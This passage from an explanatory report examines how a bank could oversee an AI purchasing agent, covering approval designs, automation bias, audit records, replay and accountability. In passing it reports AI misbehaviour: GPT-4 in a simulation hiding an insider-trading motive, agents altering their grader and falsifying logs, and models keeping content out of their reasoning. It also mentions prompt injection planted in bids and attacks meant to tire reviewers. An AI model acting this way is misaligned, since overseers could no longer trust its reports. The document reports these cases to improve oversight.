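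The checker found the mistake the next morning during a routine comparison of the previous day's incoming and outgoing money. The approver at first told colleagues that Flexcube was broken, and learned about the two unticked boxes only later that day. Citibank asked the lenders to return the principal. Managers acting for about 200 of them sent back about $385 million, but ten managers acting for another 126 kept about $500 million. Those ten had a strong reason to keep the money, because the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

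The trial judge let the lenders keep the money under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken repayment of a debt. In September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned this decision because the lenders weren't yet entitled to repayment and had notice of the mistake. Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022) reports that Citigroup reached an agreement with all ten lenders that December. The judge dismissed the case once the last of them had agreed to return their share, according to BNN Bloomberg.

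If each of three reviewers independently missed one error in ten, all three would miss only one in 1,000. Citibank had far less protection than that because its reviewers shared a false belief about the software, which made this a common-mode error among people. The emails made it worse because each gave a conclusion, that the principal was going to wash, just as the invented agent's file states that B's certificate is valid. A fourth approver who read the same emails would very likely have agreed.

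The checker who missed the error in the evening caught it the next morning by looking at different evidence, the money that had moved. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so a simple rule against paying out more than the bank had received would have blocked the transfer.

Citigroup had a similar experience in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), relaying the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. As with Revlon, the error showed up in the figures after the approvals had failed. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

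Neither case involved an AI agent, so they can't show whether people trust a language model's recommendation more or less than a colleague's. They also can't show how often layered approval fails, because errors that the second approver stops never reach the courts or the news. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. An agent that had read the manual might well have avoided this error by ticking all three boxes.

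### Experiments on people who oversee AI

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the largest experiment that included bankers. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

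One group of professionals decided without AI recommendations. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The warning evidently didn't prevent this, which suggests that printing "this recommendation may contain errors" at the top of each file may not protect a bank either.

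But even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. They found that people tended to override the AI in favour of candidates who suited their own preferences. An approver who often overrules the purchasing agent may likewise be favouring the suppliers they like rather than catching its mistakes.

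Thirteen participants gave interviews afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and said that without feedback on results they couldn't judge its performance or their own. A purchasing executive is in a similar position, since nobody learns how a rejected supplier would have performed.

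The AI in that experiment was a small statistical model that graded six traits. A language model writes paragraphs of reasons, and the research on these has more to do with automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. (The EU's AI Act mentions it by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss.)

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3%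 to 45.5%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan were given six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and about 70% chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

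The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound, so the drop on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. A bank shouldn't expect a training course to prevent this.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the judgement of three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The method would be easy to copy. The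 bank could have other models rate each decisive fact in B's file, and show the chief operating officer an amber light beside the certificate if they disagreed. But if all the models misread the same scan, a green light might make the officer less careful.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If approving B takes one click and rejecting it means writing three paragraphs of reasons, the bank will get fewer rejections than it should. According to the medical-education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is harder to verify, and explanations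 from the AI don't consistently help.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Many missed the silent defects but were highly confident. Some saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it, and others ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed it. An approver who checks that B's score adds up to 82 is running the same kind of generic check.

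*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways to make an agent's work easier to inspect. In the first of three studies, people missed small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. A bank that judged such an interface only by its approvers' opinions could therefore overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

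Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training sharply reduced the influence of a language model's estimates in a simulation of breast imaging, though the sample was small.

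*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those who didn't. Its researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions physicians would have reached without it. In that case, the trial can't show what physicians would do with a wrong assessment.

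None of these experiments involved an executive approving a supplier. The chief operating officer has a real stake in the result, unlike an online worker, and knows the bank's budget and operations well. The officer should resist bad advice on those subjects about as well as the experts did, but is closer to the inexperienced radiologists when judging name-matching accuracy and security certificates.

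### Ways to organise the review

The table compares six ways a bank can use its reviewers' time on the 500 purchases, assuming that 40 are worth more than $1 million.

| Design | What reviewers do | B's expired certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Sign all 500 purchases | They probably miss it, because the summary calls it valid |
| Approve above a threshold | Sign the 40 largest | They have time to open it, but may not |
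| Review exceptions | Read only the files that software flags | They never see it, because the file looks complete |
| Sample at random | Recheck 50 finished files against the sources | They find it if the file is in the sample, a one-in-ten chance |
| Plant known errors | Review normal files with some altered ones mixed in | The bank learns whether they notice expired certificates |
| Judge first | Record their own reading before seeing the agent's | They catch it unless they misread the date as well |

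Requiring human approval for every action may be less safe than requiring it for a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about two coding agents, one whose safeguards refer five actions a day to a person and another whose safeguards refer 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second agent's reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious one through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both build agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A dishonest bidder could attempt either attack through the text of its bid.

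A threshold reserves reviewers' attention for the purchases that matter most, although the bank has to stop people and agents from splitting purchases to stay under it. Exception review saves even more time but relies on the software to flag problems. Automation researchers distinguish errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer who sees only exceptions is bound to make errors of omission. Missing the problem with B's certificate would be one, since the agent didn't register the date as uncertain.

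Random sampling catches few errors before they do harm, but it is the only one of the six that gives the bank an unbiased estimate of its error rate. The estimate is rough. If reviewers found errors in 6 of 50 files, the true rate would probably lie between about 5% and 25%. Sampling also finds kinds of errors that nobody thought to flag.

Planting errors in files tests the approvers rather than the agent, as in the trials with physicians. The bank might alter 20 old files over a year and send them through the normal queue, with a block to prevent real awards. If the approvers caught 8, their true rate of catching such errors would probably be between 20% and 60%, which is imprecise but far better than no figure. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because approvers who are good at finding wrong totals may still overlook a wrong but plausible date. Staff may resent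 the test unless the bank uses the results to improve the files and not to punish people.

Research offers good support for having the reviewer judge first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An image of the expiry date on B's certificate makes checking easier, while a page of reasoning about B's security probably doesn't.

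Judging all four bids in full first would in effect restore the old evaluation panel. The bank can keep most of the benefit by limiting this step to the facts that separate the top two bidders. The information-security officer would receive B's certificate with no score attached, write down 30 April and the correct year, and only then see the agent's table. If the officer's date differs from the agent's, the officer needs an option besides approving or rejecting. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar option on Amazon's agent platform, where a person can change the details of a proposed action or add context before it goes ahead. In B's case, the officer would correct the date and the agent would recalculate the scores, putting C first.

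These designs work best together. For the 40 large purchases, the bank could require specialists to judge the decisive facts first and an executive to approve the award. It could review only a sample of the rest, and plant errors in both groups.

### Whether people can keep up

Sceptics argue that no arrangement of reviewers will last, because agents work too fast and do too much. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may act faster than a person could review, and that too many agents may interact for an analyst to reason about. They suggest that oversight may need help from AI. That would save time but bring back the problem of a maker and a checker that make the same mistakes.

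The argument is convincing for card payments or trades, where an agent might act thousands of times an hour, but banks award supplier contracts far less often. If a proper review takes four hours, reviewing the 40 large purchases takes 160 hours a year, or about a month of one person's work shared among several people. Reviewing all 500 would take 2,000 hours, more than a full-time job. The sanctions contract runs for three years, so waiting two days for someone to check the certificate does the bank almost no harm compared with choosing the wrong firm.

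A bank can waste this advantage by rushing, as Citibank's payment shows. The transaction was rare and very large, but the team received its instructions at about four in the afternoon and released the money shortly after six. A bank that buys an agent to cut purchasing from a month to a day may rush its approvers in the same way, for example by sending them a file at noon when the payments department expects an answer by five. It could avoid this by setting a minimum review period for large awards and keeping it even if the agent gets faster.

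The award is one decision, but the agent made hundreds of smaller ones to reach it, such as which page to rely on and whether a vague answer deserved six points or seven. Nobody can review all of those in four hours, but the approver can review the few that would change the winner, provided the bank has identified them correctly.

The 460 smaller purchases don't justify four hours each, and a manager who signs nine of them a week without opening a document is not checking them. The bank would do better to let the agent make those purchases alone up to a modest limit, record that the agent made them alone, and spend the managers' time on the sample.

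## What an audit trail must show

An audit trail is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the bank did, on what evidence and under whose authority. A file that only the buyer who ran the purchase can understand doesn't qualify. Anyone who rechecks a sample of finished purchases has to work from records, because the approver will remember little about a file signed months ago and the agent may by then run on a different model.

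*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that trade securities and proposes a simple test. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, tool calls (the agent's requests to other software), output and any human intervention. The same test works for the award to B, although purchasing agents lack the independent confirmation that a broker or exchange provides for every trade.

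### Events, explanations and evidence

An event log lists what happened and when. For the sanctions purchase, it might record that the agent opened B's certificate at 14:02, entered a date in its table a few seconds later and submitted the score sheet at 14:31. Ordinary software produces the log automatically.

An explanation is the text an agent writes about its choice, such as a paragraph recommending supplier B for its high score and current certificate. It is the easiest part of the file to read, but it comes from the system under review, so an auditor who relied on it would have no independent check on the choice.

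Evidence of why the agent chose a supplier links particular facts to the result in a way that someone else can test. For B, the evidence is the expiry line on the certificate, the date the agent entered, the rule that compared this date with the bid deadline, and the 10 points B received as a result. Anyone can enter the correct date, recalculate the scores and find that B drops to 72 points and C wins. The certificate therefore decided the purchase, whether or not the agent's explanation mentions it.

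Ren and colleagues rank evidence by how independent it is of the agent. They put the agent's own reasoning at the bottom, followed by internal logs, reruns and stress tests, and inspection of the model's internals, with confirmation from an outside party at the top.

A bank can log every event and still not know why the agent chose a supplier. Suppose the agent gave B seven of the 10 points for support. The log contains the pages given to the model and the score it produced, but no explanation of how the model's calculations led to that score. The bank can learn some of the reasons by experiment. If it deletes B's promise of a 24-hour helpline, scores the bid again several times and usually gets a five, the promise was probably worth about two points. Explaining the score for matching accuracy would take far more experiments, because that score is out of 40 and depends on many passages.

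The decisive step is also hard to find in a long log. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Zhang, Yin and colleagues of automated methods for diagnosing failures in teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### A minimum record for the sanctions purchase

Banks have little official guidance on exactly which records to keep. Ren and colleagues reviewed the main supervisory texts that bear on trading agents, including American, British, Canadian and EU ones, and found that none prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions. The review covers trading, so it doesn't rule out a more specific rule for purchasing.

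None of the studies in the survey recorded all five items that the survey's test requires: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from an order to its purpose, the model version and human intervention. The closest recorded three. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so the count is provisional.

The invented bank therefore has to design its own record. This one has 12 fields, filled in for the award to B:

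| Field | Entry for the award to B | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Sanctions screening for three years at $9 million, with the scoring weights fixed before bids arrived | Buyer |
| Document versions | Copies of all four bids and the certificate as the bank received them, each with a digital fingerprint | Document store |
| Passages relied on | Picture of the certificate's expiry line, beside the date the agent entered | Agent picks the passage, document store supplies the picture |
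| Model and prompt version | Exact model release, instructions and settings | Software that runs the agent |
| Tool calls | Every document opened and every register or sanctions search, with the reply | Gateway between the agent and other systems |
| Rules applied | Certificate must be current on 30 June: pass | Rule engine |
| Scores | B 82, C 78, D 71, A 66, with the points for each criterion | Score sheet |
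| Rejected alternatives | C, four points behind, then D and A, with the reasons each lost points | Score sheet |
| Authority used | Agent may recommend; chief operating officer may commit up to $10 million | Register of delegated authority |
| Approver | Chief operating officer, by name, with date and time | Approval system |
| What the approver saw | The summary as it appeared on screen; certificate not opened | Approval system |
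| Outcome | Contract, supplier register entry, later performance and corrections | Contract system and risk team |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does the code.

Most of the entries come from systems the agent doesn't control. Ren and colleagues apply the same principle in an example record of a fictional share order, where only the agent's reasons and confidence are self-reported. The bank could save money by letting the agent fill in all 12 fields, but the whole record would then be the agent's own account of what it did.

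Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a shorter record of five things: where the evidence came from, any objections raised in advance, who was responsible for the decision, whether the organisation could still halt or reverse it, and how things turned out. Someone must record all but the last before anyone acts on the decision. They designed the record mainly for companies that build advanced AI, but argue that banks and other users should keep it too. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

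The 12 fields don't cover challenges to the recommendation or whether the decision can be reversed, and the bank should add a field for each. In B's case, the first would record that nobody challenged the recommendation, which would be useful to know before signing a $9 million contract. The second would record that the bank could withdraw freely until it signed, and after that only on the contract's terms.

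Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. An examiner who doesn't understand why the agent was scoring bids at all would then know whom to ask.

### How an examiner finds the wrong date

A year after the award, an examiner picks the file at random, knowing nothing about the certificate. B beat C by four points, so the examiner looks for any single fact worth more than that and finds the certificate, worth 10. The record shows the picture of the expiry line next to the date in the agent's table, and the years differ. The rule engine compared the dates correctly, so the error was in the reading. With the right year, C wins by six points, and the examiner might establish all this in 20 minutes.

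The approval fields help explain why nobody caught the mistake. The summary listed the certificate as valid, and the chief operating officer never opened the certificate.

The examiner would probably have passed the file if it had contained only an event log and an explanation. She would have seen in the log that the agent opened the certificate and read in the explanation that it was current. The file also needs a stored copy of the certificate. If B renewed its certificate in September and the file contained only a link to B's website, the examiner would open the new certificate and find nothing wrong.

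The examiner must next find out what else the mistake affected. Ren and colleagues recommend linking records so that a reviewer can trace a fault back to its source and forward to every decision that relied on it. The links would lead from the agent's table to the supplier register, and then to the other department's purchase from B in the autumn. None of the trading agents in the survey records which later decisions relied on which stored belief.

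The examiner's shortcut works because one fact decided the purchase. It would miss three scores for matching accuracy that were each two points too high, and someone would have to read the bids to find those errors.

### Running the purchase again

An auditor can recalculate a spreadsheet and get the same total, but rerunning an agent, known as replay, gives a much less certain answer. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), as described by Ren and colleagues, reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. The leading models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs but were right only 20% to 42% of the time.

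If the bank's agent reads B's certificate correctly on a rerun, this doesn't show that it did so the first time.

Vendor updates make replay harder still. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first, but after that about 9% of decisions no longer matched, and the third and fourth releases changed different cases. All the changes were towards caution, so some may have been improvements, but an auditor using the new release couldn't recover the old one's decisions. A newer model in the series also did not accept a setting that reduces randomness, which auditors would want for a replay.

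Randomness affects some models more than others. With the randomness setting at zero, a small model that Han ran locally reached the same verdict every time. Otherwise, it matched its most common verdict in only 83% to 91% of runs, and in 74% to 79% when ten agents shared the work. Hosted models were much steadier. One gave a different verdict in only one of 960 runs, when it turned a clear loan approval into a referral, and its reason would have looked sensible in a file. The leading models in *Replayable Financial Agents* varied more than the hosted models did, perhaps because those agents used tools and had more opportunities to diverge.

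Even a simple model with no randomness can fail to reproduce its earlier decisions after it is refitted. Han built a small statistical credit model, then refitted it on more data without changing the rules. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall but gave different results on 23 of 1,937 applications. One applicant's risk score moved from 0.5580 to 0.5488, across the cut-off of 0.55, so a denial became a referral, and only the old version could reproduce the denial. When suppliers' scores are close, a small shift can likewise change which one wins.

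Perfect replay also doesn't show that a decision was sound. In another of Han's tests, a small language model processed 32 real credit applications and produced the same output, word for word, every time. It approved all 32, including 12 that the earlier credit model had denied. A purchasing agent that always chose the first bidder would do equally well on a test of repeatability.

Replay is more useful for estimating how often an error occurs. The bank could give B's stored certificate to the same model 50 times. If the model misread the year 45 times, the bank should recheck every certificate with that layout, whereas a single misreading would look more like bad luck. The test requires the original model, which the vendor may have retired. A bank can keep an old version of a model that it runs on its own computers, but usually not one that it reaches over the internet.

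Han uses the term "verifiability gap" for the shortfall between the evidence that an agent's authority calls for and the evidence the firm has kept. In a simplified form:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The required amount rises with the agent's authority and depends on who is asking, since a supervisor may want more than a losing bidder. The available amount depends on whether the bank can explain the decision faithfully and reconstruct how the agent reached it. The gap between the two amounts is specific to each decision. An order for printer paper with a stored price comparison may have no gap. The award to B has a large gap if the file contains only the word "pass", and the gap would be just as large if B's certificate had been valid.

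The bank can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping more evidence from each step, or preserving the model and settings. The bank mostly controls what evidence it keeps, but it depends on the vendor to preserve a hosted model. Han also shows mathematically that storing more data doesn't help anyone reconstruct a decision if the data is unrelated to it, so a large log can't make up for a missing expiry date.

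The formula has no agreed units for a purchase, and Han didn't measure the gap for any real decision. It is best used to decide how much to record before raising an agent's authority.

### Whether the agent's written reasoning is a record

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A bank might keep this text as evidence of how the model got from the pages it read to the score it gave, since the model wrote it while working and not afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the text for signs of misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the method might not last.

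In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December technical report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Reading an expiry date takes a person a few seconds, so a purchasing agent could easily work out whether B's certificate had expired without writing anything about it. A fact may therefore have decided the award even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

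AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that these models were following explicit instructions and that AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. A dishonest bidder could plant such an instruction in a bid that a bank's agent reads.

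OpenAI's published view on monitoring models through their reasoning became less optimistic during 2026. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. It based this on two proxies that it acknowledged were imperfect: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes.

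The decline may not be inevitable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This helped all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. A bank that rents a model can't add this training itself, but it could ask the vendor about it.

Studies of financial tasks give more direct reasons for caution. According to Ren and colleagues, AlMarri and colleagues (2025) asked models which inputs had mattered in classifying financial data, and the answers didn't match what had driven the results. In a simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), GPT-4 traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model and the researchers deliberately put it under pressure, so the result doesn't show how often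 a current purchasing agent would do the same. It does show that a fluent report can give a false reason for a decision, when an auditor needs the real one.

The bank should still keep the written reasoning, labelled as the agent's own account. If the reasoning contains the wrong year, an examiner will find the mistake faster there than anywhere else in the file. But if it only repeats that the certificate is current, the examiner still has to check the certificate.

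### Vendors, confidential bids and volume

If the bank rents its agent from a vendor, the instructions and tool calls may be stored on the vendor's servers, where the vendor decides how long to keep them. A contract can require the vendor to give the bank access, but the bank is safer if it routes the agent's traffic through its own gateway and saves a copy as the work happens. The gateway will still miss some things, such as instructions that the vendor's product adds where the bank can't see them.

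The bank also has to keep the records long enough. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires firms to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Six months would be too short here, whether or not a purchasing agent counts as high-risk, because the contract runs for three years and the examiner arrives after one year.

Bids contain prices and security details that competitors shouldn't see. If supplier C asks why it lost, the bank can't hand over supplier B's bid. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping the content of a record secret, but never its existence. The bank could let many staff see that a record exists, who made the decision and whether anyone objected, but allow only auditors and supervisors to open the bids.

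Fingerprints are useful for this too, because the log can refer to a bid without containing its text. But they don't protect very short entries, because someone who wanted to know B's price could calculate the fingerprint of every likely price and see which one matched.

If an agent makes 500 purchases a year, with 12 steps per purchase and 20 log lines per step, the bank accumulates 120,000 lines a year. It can store these cheaply, but nobody will read them. The 12 fields therefore serve as an index that an examiner can use to find the few lines that matter.

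Ren and colleagues have proposed, but not built or tested, having another AI agent do some of the reading. This auditor would have read-only access, run on a different family of models from the agent under review, and cite a specific record for every finding. A person would sign off on the result. For B, such an agent could compare the picture of every expiry line with the date in the table in all 500 files, instead of a sample of 50, although it might misread some of the same scans.

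### Logs that an agent or an employee could alter

A detailed log is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. They conclude that the system monitoring an agent should write the log, never the agent itself. The bank should also deny its agent permission to edit the log. The employees who run the log could still alter it, and one of them might want to help B.

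Chained hashes make such changes visible because each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a modern method, nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same hash.

Suppose entry 41 records the wrong expiry date and has the hash 9c4e (real hashes are much longer). Entry 42 contains 9c4e along with the compliance pass, and entry 43 contains the hash of entry 42. If an employee later corrects the date in entry 41 to hide the mistake, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. Updating entry 42 changes that entry's hash and breaks the link to entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

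An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 41 onwards. To detect this, the bank can send the latest hash each day to someone whose records the employee cannot change, such as internal audit or another firm. The rewritten log will not match the hash they hold. The same comparison reveals whether the last few entries have been deleted, provided they were in the log when the bank sent the hash.

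If the hashes match, the logged entries haven't changed since the bank sent the hash, but they may still be false. The agent misread the certificate before entry 41 went into the log, so the entry would pass every check with the wrong year in it. The tamper-evident log in SAFR has the same limit. A chain also can't reveal a phone call that nobody logged, and it can't identify the author of an entry unless the bank adds digital signatures.

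A chain detects a change but can't restore the original, so the bank needs a separate backup. According to Ren and colleagues, American rules similarly require securities brokers that keep electronic records to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or an audit trail from which they can recreate an altered or deleted record.

### The thinner records of human buyers

This is a demanding standard, and human buyers have never kept records that meet it. An evaluator's file typically contains a score sheet, a few emails and a sentence or two of reasons. Nobody records which pages the evaluator skipped, and nobody can repeat last June's evaluation exactly as the evaluator made it. People also sometimes give reasons that aren't the real ones. An evaluator who raised supplier B's score after a friendly lunch with its staff is unlikely to write that down. A bank that rejects an agent because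 the agent's records are imperfect may end up with a process it understands even less.

People do write down less than the agent does, but the old file had several authors who had each read the documents, so a wrong date in one place could clash with the right date in another. The agent's file may be a hundred times longer and contain no such clash. With the old file, an auditor could also ask the information-security officer what the certificate looked like, and the officer might misremember but would provide a second account.

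A fuller record partly makes up for these lost readings, and ordinary software can produce most of it at little cost. Some of the fields, particularly the one recording what the approver saw, would improve human purchasing too. For the 460 smaller purchases, the bank could keep only the stored documents, the model version, the scores and the outcome, which is more than many clerks' files contain.

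## Who answers for the choice

The examiner who finds the wrong date in B's file can work out how the bank chose B over C. The board will then want to know who is accountable. Several people could give it different but defensible answers, because being accountable can mean causing a result, owing an explanation for it, being open to punishment, or paying for the loss.

### One mistake, several kinds of accountability

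A driver who hits a parked car while reading a text message caused the damage, has to explain it, risks a fine and owes the owner a repair. When an AI agent picks the wrong supplier for a bank, these kinds of accountability fall on different people.

The agent is accountable only in the sense that it caused the error by misreading the year. A fine or a dismissal would mean nothing to it, and it has no money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them.

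Suppose the invented bank is British and rents its agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. A team in procurement configured the agent. The chief information officer is in charge of it, and the chief operating officer approved the award to B.

| Party | Part in causing the choice of B | Owes an explanation to | Open to sanction | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that misread the year | The vendor | Rarely, because bank supervisors don't normally regulate it | Usually nothing to the bank |
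| Agent's vendor | Sold an agent that scores bids from its own table | The bank, as far as the contract requires | May lose the contract | Up to the limit in the contract |
| Team that configured the agent | Added no second reading of certificates | The chief information officer | Internal discipline | Nothing |
| Chief operating officer | Signed without opening the certificate | The board and the supervisor | A personal fine, if the officer's oversight was unreasonable | Any personal fine |
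| Chief information officer | Put the agent to work in place of the specialists | The board and the supervisor | A personal fine, on the same condition | Any personal fine |
| Board | Allowed agents to evaluate large purchases | Shareholders and the supervisor | Directors may lose their seats | Usually nothing, because the bank bears the loss |

The model developer is closest to the misreading but faces the least risk from it. The two executives are the most exposed to punishment, although they never handled the date. The bank's shareholders, who had no part in the purchase, pay most of the money.

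Causation is a poor guide to blame here because many people could have prevented the mistake, and their omissions don't all deserve the same punishment. The bank would have chosen C if the developer had made the model better at reading scans, if the team had added a second reading, if the chief information officer had kept the security specialist's check, or if the chief operating officer had opened one page.

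### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave an early version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is morally and legally responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if the maker or operator can predict the machine's behaviour. (Matthias relies on this premise in drawing the conclusion.)
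3. Nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave in future.
4. The maker and operator therefore can't be responsible for what such a machine does.
5. Society must either stop using these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

The third premise fits B's certificate fairly well. Nobody at the developer, the vendor or the bank wrote a faulty rule for reading dates, and nobody could have known the agent would misread that digit on that page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument that the less people can control a technology or intervene in its behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

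Later philosophers have divided the gap into four. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the misreading. There is a moral accountability gap if the chief operating officer can't give reasons for choosing B because the reasons were the agent's. There is a public accountability gap if outsiders with a right to an explanation can't get one. There is an active responsibility gap if the people who build and run the agent don't see preventing its mistakes as their job. Good records help with the two accountability gaps and a named owner helps with the active responsibility gap, but neither closes the culpability gap if nobody did anything wrong.

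Critics of Matthias usually dispute the second premise. The bank couldn't predict that the agent would misread B's certificate, but it could easily predict that the agent would misread some certificates. An employer can't foresee each mistake its staff will make either, and nobody thinks this excuses the employer. Some philosophers add that the agent has no right of its own to act and does so only on the bank's behalf, with the bank's permission. On their view, the bank therefore accepts responsibility when it delegates the work, before anything has gone wrong.

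This reply is convincing for the bank as a whole, because a firm that saves months of staff time by using an agent should explain the agent's mistakes and pay for them. It is less convincing for individual blame. If the bank had tested the agent thoroughly and asked a specialist to check the certificate, but still got the date wrong, it would owe compensation to anyone it harmed, though perhaps no one would deserve punishment, as with ordinary accidents. The reply also leaves open who inside the bank should answer for the mistake, so the people in the table could all blame one another.

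### When blame falls on the nearest person

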